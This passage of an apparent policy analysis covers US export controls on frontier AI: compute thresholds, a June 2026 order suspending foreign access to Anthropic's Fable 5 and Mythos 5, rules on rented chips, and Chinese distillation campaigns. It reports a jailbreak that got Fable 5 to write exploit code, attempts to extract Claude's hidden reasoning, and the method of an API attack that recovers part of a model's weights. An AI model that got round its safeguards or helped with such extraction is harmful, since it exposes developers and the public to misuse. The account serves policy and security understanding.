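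By 2026 the threshold, which was meant to mark the next generation of dangerous models, had become a poor guide to which models were dangerous. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, OpenAI could have sold copies of GPT-5 abroad in August 2025 without a licence under ECCN 4E091, even if BIS had been enforcing the rule. Chinese developers have used at most about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a fifth of the threshold. Yet AISI found that one of their open models, GLM-5.2, was only about four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking.

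Better tools and a larger token allowance improve a model's results without changing its total training compute, and distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities with much less compute. BIS was worried about models trained on chemical or biological data, but a model that handles only protein sequences can take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and still be useful for making a weapon.

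A fixed compute threshold also gets out of date. BIS observed that leading developers increase the scale of their training by several multiples each year. If they triple it every year, a frontier model from January 2025 will have used a ninth of the training compute of one from January 2027, and many models may be above the threshold by then. Note 2 was a sensible answer, since it would have raised the threshold and released closed models from control as open ones caught up. But nothing in the rule would have lowered the threshold when developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

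Counting the operations can be difficult too. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, which requires it to generate a huge number of practice answers. BIS counted later training but not the collection and curation of data, and it is not obvious whether generating practice answers counts as training or as data collection. For a developer close to the threshold, that classification could determine whether it needs a licence. Outsiders can check the count only roughly, so a government has to rely on the developer's own records.

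Testing a model's abilities directly avoids most of these problems. The Chinese ranking test partly does this and would probably catch an efficient model that the other two tests miss. But popularity and training efficiency are weak reasons to restrict a model, and public rankings measure danger only indirectly. Government laboratories such as AISI and the American CAISI already run tests of hacking ability that would be a better basis for a licence decision.

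Such tests take time and skilled staff, so nobody can run them on every new model. Compute is therefore still useful as a first filter for deciding which models a government should test, with a threshold much lower than 10²⁶. The licence requirement could then depend on the test results. Developers would have less certainty in advance than under a fixed compute threshold, but they would not need a licence for a large model that turned out to be harmless, and a small, dangerous model would be less likely to go abroad unnoticed.

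## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

A licence rule for weights does not cover a bank in Mumbai that sends questions to a model in Virginia, because the bank never receives the weights. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that such remote use was not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether the law allowed such an order.

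### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company that asks how the rules apply to its business. In a January 2009 opinion, BIS said that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its reason, as quoted by WilmerHale, was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR cover those three kinds of item, but computing capacity is a service. BIS issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014. According to Mondaq, companies across the industry relied on all three, and BIS still had them on its website in the summer of 2026.

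BIS took the same view of hosted software. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let people abroad use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. An engineer in Brazil could therefore use American design software through a web browser without the company needing a licence, but e-mailing her the program would be an export.

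The bank in Mumbai is in much the same position as the engineer, since it gets results but never has a copy of the program. The comparison is weakest for controlled technology, because design software mostly works on what the engineer puts in, whereas a model can write out technical information that the customer did not already have.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, a presidential executive order had created a voluntary scheme for developers to show frontier models to the government before release.

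Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government learned of the researchers' report before it acted. Other details of what led the government to act are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

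Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

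Anthropic switched off both models for everybody, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives some idea of where a customer is, but the order covered a French citizen in Chicago as well as one in Paris. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government treated every developer this way.

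After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, citing "significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his decision to drop the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, which is understandable because the government had a list of its users, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

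Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He wrote that "a license is no longer required" for exports of either one, deemed exports included, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Some later accounts call this a partial reversal, but that describes only the letter of 26 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic announced the same day that access to Mythos 5 was restored, though still only for selected partners. It had so far readmitted a set of American organisations and was working with the government to extend access to others at home and abroad, but the remaining limits no longer came from a licence requirement.

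Before the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### Is a model technology, and does a reply release it?

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military-intelligence user in a country such as China or Russia.

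Under either provision, the government needs an item to control and an export of that item. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows that the order relied on the usual EAR definitions of exports, reexports, transfers and releases. Asking a model a question does not obviously fit any of them. Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers on the theory that this was not an export, but it would have had to decide within 90 minutes, and its executives could have been prosecuted if they were wrong.

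Model weights can reasonably be considered technology, and BIS had classed advanced weights that way in ECCN 4E091. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control. The Mayer Brown lawyers' objection that Lutnick named no item the models were needed for still applies. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word was already there in 1996, long before today's AI models.

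If the weights are technology, the order had a reasonably firm legal basis for covering the few foreign employees who work with them directly, because giving those employees access probably releases technology to them. Rozenshtein points out that a control limited to weights would not have affected ordinary customers but might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

For everyone else, the government had to treat a reply as an export of the model. The EAR's definition of an export requires an "actual shipment or transmission". When a customer in Singapore uses a model in Virginia, the server transmits a few paragraphs of text, and the weights stay in Virginia. If Anthropic's cloud partner sent a copy of the weights to a data centre in Singapore, that would be an export of the weights, whoever used the model afterwards.

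Sharing technology with a foreign national in Chicago can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country, but only if a release reveals the technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. A Fable 5 user does not see the model's weights, even briefly.

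The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a customer who collects enough answers can train a model on them. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to count the mere possibility of extraction for a model but not for an ordinary program. The government's argument might also justify requiring a licence for a customer who sends millions of systematic questions, but hardly for one who wants help with a spreadsheet.

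### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

Even if a model's reply is an export, section 744.22 is about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, while the June order covered Canadians, Japanese and Anthropic's British staff. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for restricting every foreign person because of that worry.

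Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated fear was diversion. This is the government's best argument for restricting access beyond China. Chips sent to Canada have to be smuggled onwards, but a Chinese officer can open an account under a Canadian name in minutes. If Anthropic can't distinguish that officer from a real Canadian customer, a restriction on China alone would achieve little.

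An impostor could just as easily open an account under an American name, so nationality does not separate safe accounts from dangerous ones. An order based on the risk of diversion by impostors should therefore either cover American users too or require better identity checks. The order amounted to a ban on all users only because Anthropic had no other way to comply.

The breadth also broke with normal practice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has regularly sent private is-informed letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, often before wider public rules. A chip maker that gets such a letter can stop one shipment and continue selling to everyone else.

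Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it might support a worldwide control more easily, but it has its own procedure. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that they said the section requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other developers' models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. There appears to be no public reply.

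Both provisions look like a poor basis for the order as the government applied it. Section 744.22 lets the government act quickly by private letter, but it applies to certain countries. Section 4817 is broader but seems to call for a slower process. Under either provision, the government would have to win the argument about replies.

The law behind the Treasury's sanctions on Russia might offer another legal basis for controlling access to hosted models. Those sanctions already cover some cloud services, so the law can apply to services as well as goods. According to *Harvard Law Review*, however, this basis is even weaker, because the law bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model and its answers.

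### Controlled information in a model's answers

The government can make a stronger argument without abandoning the old advisory opinions, which never protected a company that sent controlled technology to a foreign user. If a customer in Shanghai asks an American model how to build a controlled radar component and gets a correct, unpublished design, the developer has transmitted the design to China. The developer would need a licence to e-mail the same text, and it shouldn't matter that a model wrote it.

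Just Security argues that using a hosted model already counts as an export, both under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and under the State Department's separate rules on military items. The exporter would be the company that runs the model and gives the user access, at least when it also developed the model, because it can control what goes out. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company might be liable even if the user had tricked the model. When a cloud company runs another firm's model, it is less clear which of them is the exporter.

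The exclusion for published information would cover many answers, since models learn largely from public text. It would not cover all of them, because a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. Sending that design to one customer in a private reply does not publish it, even if the service is open to the public.

Rozenshtein applies this to hacking. Export controls can cover software for carrying out cyberattacks, and working exploit code, or advice on developing it, may be information necessary for such software. The user clearly receives such an answer, so this reasoning doesn't depend on whether the user has received the model. The Law Reform Institute's tests on military equipment suggest that the problem is not limited to Fable 5.

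This theory is hard to turn into a workable rule. An expert may need hours to decide whether a document contains controlled technology, and the answer depends on who receives it and where. The same text might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if it goes to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A model would have to decide within seconds, and its user may lie about who and where they are. For their own employees, AI companies can adopt the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors use, which combine staff screening, access controls and records of use. They could not easily do the same for hundreds of millions of customers.

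It also supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. A licence requirement for exploit code would still let a Brazilian law firm use Fable 5 to translate contracts. *Harvard Law Review* notes that the letter applied to the two models themselves and didn't mention particular outputs. To justify cutting off every foreign user because of a few possible answers, the government would have to show that the filters didn't work well enough to stop them.

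Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, but Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. However, the government published no technical evidence for its position, and anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison. If the comparison is right, the reported jailbreak gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it could not get elsewhere.

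The order can still reasonably be defended as an emergency measure. On 12 June officials could not be certain that the reported trick was the only one, and the model behind the filters was among the best in the world at breaking into computers. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) finds the government's position persuasive because officials can stop the possible export first and settle the technical merits later. That reasoning could justify a pause of a few days, but it becomes weaker the longer the pause lasts and the less the government explains. It also doesn't resolve whether a model's reply is an export at all.

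### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

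Congress has largely exempted export-control decisions from the statute that normally governs judicial review of government agencies. A challenger therefore can't simply argue that an order was unreasonable and usually has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The argument that a model's reply is not an export does challenge the department's legal powers, since without an export it would have had nothing to license.

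Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed its complaint, which left little for a court to cancel. The case appears to have no reported decision as of early December 2026. The government has not conceded that it lacked the authority, so it could send another developer a similar letter and start the same dispute again.

### Export control as leverage

In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed there had been no interagency review. BIS needs the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off on a licence application, but not on an is-informed letter. That may be correct for section 744.22,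 but it doesn't fully answer the House members' question about section 4817.

Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a scheme meant to be voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process set out in the executive order. He came close to saying that a developer that does not volunteer risks a letter from BIS.

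Events in June suggest that the threat works. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model the same day and, at the government's request, gave it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. By the end of the month Anthropic had promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, so the order does not explain all of this cooperation, though it probably explains some of the speed.

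An is-informed letter gives the government leverage because it takes effect at once and costs the recipient money every day. Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk took six months to produce a judgment, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. Even a developer with an excellent legal case would probably prefer to negotiate. Doubts about the law therefore reduce the government's leverage much less than one might expect, at least until a company is willing to lose half a year's sales to test the law in court.

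This kind of leverage can do some good. Congress has passed no general law on releasing dangerous models, and the letter led to a stronger safeguard in less than three weeks. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but through a statutory process with clear standards and a basis in technical facts. Under the June order, nobody outside the government knew how dangerous a jailbreak had to be to prompt a letter, or why only Anthropic received one. Secretary Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with the company, publicly celebrated the order. He may have had no part in it, but without published criteria it's hard to show that such an order isn't a punishment.

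Kessler expects the government to write more rules for frontier releases. BIS could start by using the EAR's temporary category for newly identified items, ECCN 0Y521, to publish a technical threshold that applies to every developer, as the Mayer Brown lawyers suggest. It would still need to decide whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because a threshold for models would not by itself cover people who only query them.

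### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle this with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting American chips, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access much more broadly. The term covers a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is subject to American jurisdiction and physically somewhere else, if the Commerce Secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

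A model on a server in Virginia seems to meet this definition, because everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR. The user's location would hardly matter, since a French citizen in Chicago is also a foreign person using an item from somewhere else. Under the bill, Lutnick could have required a licence for foreign use of Fable 5 without arguing that a reply releases the model. He would still have needed to make a finding of serious risk and keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, although the committees could not veto the regulations.

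Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that the department lacked power over remote use, since Congress would not need to grant a power the department already had. This argument is only moderately persuasive on its own, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm an agency's existing power. BIS's own support for the bill is stronger evidence. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because BIS believed it needed the authority.

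The Senate had still not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS acted on chips without waiting for Congress. Since October 2023 it had restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not made clear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries bought large numbers of chips, and some rented them to Chinese companies.

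Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by renting a little from each.

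A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure of 758 H100s, and 334 for the newer B200. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about seven years to repeat GPT-5's training, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute. The same chips would fill about 47 two-server installations, each able to run a very large model. A Chinese company below the threshold can therefore rent enough computing power for a serious hacking programme, but far too little to train a frontier model in a useful time.

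The rule applies even if the chips do not move. A data centre in Malaysia that takes on a large Chinese tenant is changing the use of its chips, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer. Centres that already had such tenants have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence to keep them. Suppliers have to ask a data centre for details of how it checks its customers. If the centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. It makes an exception for chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

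BIS has a better legal footing here than Lutnick had in June. The chips are exported physical goods, and controlling exports according to their intended use is an old practice. Formally, BIS is still licensing the movement of chips and has not declared computing time to be an export. But when it requires a licence for a new tenant even though no chips have moved, it is in effect regulating a service. WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

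BIS also now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and has invited violators to report themselves. This is hard on companies that relied on the 2009 opinion. BIS could argue that the opinion was about selling computing capacity, while the 2023 rule was about exporting the chips that supply it, but a company renting out chips in Singapore could reasonably have missed the difference.

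### Renting chips, using a model and receiving weights

A customer who rents chips, unlike one who uses a hosted model, decides what runs on them and can train a model of its own. American law treated rented chips, hosted models and copies of weights as follows in early December 2026:

| Arrangement | What the foreign customer gets | Licence position |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips in a data centre abroad | Computing power for its own programs | Licence needed above 12 million TPP if the customer or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
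| Renting chips in an American data centre | The same | Outside section 744.24, because nobody has exported the chips |
| Using a hosted model | Answers | No general licence requirement; controlled information in an answer may need a licence; BIS could send the developer another letter |
| Receiving weights | A copy it can run | An export, but with no special category for weights since November; general controls on users and uses still apply |

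The second row looks like a large gap, since a Chinese company could rent the same 758 chips in Virginia without coming under the new rule. But the government at least has direct authority over the operator in Virginia, and the Remote Access Security Act would let the government require a licence.

Many services combine these arrangements. A firm in Singapore might rent chips, train a model on them and supply the model to a Chinese company that never uses the chips itself. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies, so the firm could not avoid the rule simply by acting as a go-between.

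Ordinary use of a hosted model in that Singapore data centre is harder to classify. Suppose the service runs on 5,000 H100s and Chinese companies send a tenth of the questions. Their share of the work amounts to 500 chips, which is below the limit, but each of their questions might go to any of the 5,000 chips, which is far above it. If BIS treats answering questions as providing access to computing power, whether the provider needs a licence depends on whether BIS counts 500 chips or all 5,000.

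## Copying a hosted model's abilities from its answers

Hosting keeps the weights with the developer, but a customer who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model to give similar ones. This practice, called distillation, doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. Limits on outgoing data don't stop it, because the answers are what the developer sells. In 2026, American developers and security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, GPT and other models this way, in campaigns of up to 151 million exchanges.

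### How distillation works

The model being copied is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The copier first assembles a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see if it works. Finally it fine-tunes the student on what is left. For each answer, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

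loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the task and the earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer and p is the probability the student assigns to each one. The loss would be zero if the student assigned a probability of 1 to every token.

The copier can also have the student generate several answers, use the teacher to score them, and train the student to produce answers like the high-scoring ones more often. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers in this way.

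The imitation step is cheap. Suppose each of 151 million exchanges yields 1,000 tokens, or 151 billion in all. To train a student with 41 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 3, on all of them takes:

6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (1.51 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.7 × 10²² operations

That is about 0.4 percent of the computing the same model would need for an original training run on 40 trillion tokens. The 758 H100s that a Chinese company may rent abroad without an American licence could do the copying in about a day and a half. But the copier still has to start with a capable student model, and nearly all the computing goes into making one.

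### What the student gets and what it lacks

Distillation from a strong model can evidently improve a small model a great deal. In one of the clearest public tests, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by its own R1 model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by letting it practise on problems.

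DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could read all of its reasoning. Models like R1 and Claude write out their working before they answer, and the working is often much longer than the answer. A student model trained on the working for an equation can imitate each step, rather than having to find the method from the final answer alone. Developers of closed models therefore usually hide the working and show customers a summary.

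Copiers try hard to obtain a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the few successful methods in a larger campaign.

A student model acquires only skills and facts contained in its own training or the collected answers. In an April 2026 White House memorandum, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly wrote that copies do not reproduce the original's full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He warned that they can still appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International.

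The copy also lacks most of the original model's safeguards, since a copier has no reason to train it on refusals. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, but it published no figures. If the finding is right, a host cannot prevent dangerous abilities from being copied just by blocking dangerous questions, because reasoning learned from ordinary answers also helps with dangerous work.

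### Recovering actual weights through an API

A student model learns to imitate the teacher's behavior but ends up with different weights. Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), however, recovered some of the actual weights of hosted models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

One attack exploits the model's last step, which multiplies a row of d internal numbers by a table of weights to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens while d is 2,048. Every complete list of 50,000 scores is therefore a mixture of the same 2,048 basic lists. If an attacker collects more than 2,048 complete lists, the extra ones can be calculated from the others, which reveals d. The same algebra recovers the table itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

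APIs did not return complete lists of scores, but some reported probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined the two features to work out the remaining scores. They recovered the whole final table of two small OpenAI models for under $20, which showed that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found d for the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

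The table is a small part of a large model. If d were 10,000 and the vocabulary 130,000, for example, the table would hold 1.3 billion numbers, or 0.13 percent of the weights in a trillion-weight model. It cannot run by itself, and the method does not recover the layers before it. Nobody appears to have published a way to recover a whole frontier model through an API. Hosting has protected the weights from customers quite well, and the accusations of 2026 are about copying abilities rather than weights.

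### Accounts and exchanges

OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives on 12 February 2026 that it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning to longer processes that include data cleaning and training on preferences. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model.

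Anthropic published the most detailed counts, in February, June and September. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports the June figures.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across the three February campaigns |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Included in the 24,000 |
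| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
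| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a resale service to collect such conversations. It gave no totals for either.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The laboratories mostly reached it through resellers known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen payment details. The resellers also have many ordinary customers. A spring 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes one wholesaler that handles over $1 million of API use a day and supplies more than 70 smaller resellers. A fraudulent account may therefore belong to someone who just wants help with programming, so the number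 of accounts is a poor measure of how much distillation took place.

The exchange counts also cover more than direct copying. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The relayed requests contained sensitive material, including login details for a Russian government database, so customers who had chosen a Chinese model were unknowingly sending secrets to an American company.

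### Who has checked the accusations

Anthropic made the attributions itself, using internet addresses, payment patterns and information attached to requests. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and that, in some cases, other companies saw the same actors on their own services. OpenAI's separate complaint about DeepSeek lends some support to Anthropic's account. But both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and neither has released enough evidence for an outsider to repeat the analysis.

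The NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the broad accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's September list. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they did not explain how much of their case came from the U.S. companies.

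Some details in their advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a list of models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the GPT-5 claim can only be true of later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about ten weeks when they wrote, which was enough time for some late fine-tuning but not much more. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for dates.

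The accused firms have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories named by Anthropic in February had responded. DeepSeek's researchers had already said in 2025, during peer review of their R1 paper for *Nature*, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they accepted that its web training data would include some AI-written text. China's government rejected the accusations in September and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

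Chinese laboratories are not the only ones to train on a competitor's answers. Tom's Hardware, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Computer Weekly reports that American developers are also accused of training on other people's work without permission. Using fake accounts and stolen cards to obtain answers is harder to excuse than either practice.

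### The American government's response

Kratsios's memorandum of 23 April was the first major American response, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he accused entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems". He promised to share information with American developers, help them detect copying, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes a later presidential memorandum that told defence and intelligence officials to work with willing companies to protect models from theft or replication.

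The day before Kratsios's memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require official assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted prosecutors to treat distillation as industrial espionage and Congress to define it as a controlled transfer of technology. Such a law would settle part of the dispute over whether a model's answers are exports. But the committee's proposed definition is broad enough to cover anyone who breaks a developer's terms of service by using answers to improve a competing model, which could include a small American start-up.

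The government was much slower to punish anyone. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. As of June 2026 the administration still had not done so, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). In November the department blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but for suspected chip diversion. Alibaba's denial, reported in Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, was also about chips. No laboratory appears to have faced sanctions for distillation by early December.

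Blacklisting might not have stopped the copying. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and Anthropic still counted more than three million exchanges with it in the summer of 2026. A company that already uses false names to reach Claude loses little when a seller is forbidden to deal with it openly. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the American policy institute IAPS, argues that the government should link its response to the copying with China's access to advanced chips. That would at least threaten the laboratories' supply of chips, which they cannot easily get under another name.

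### How much of China's progress distillation explains

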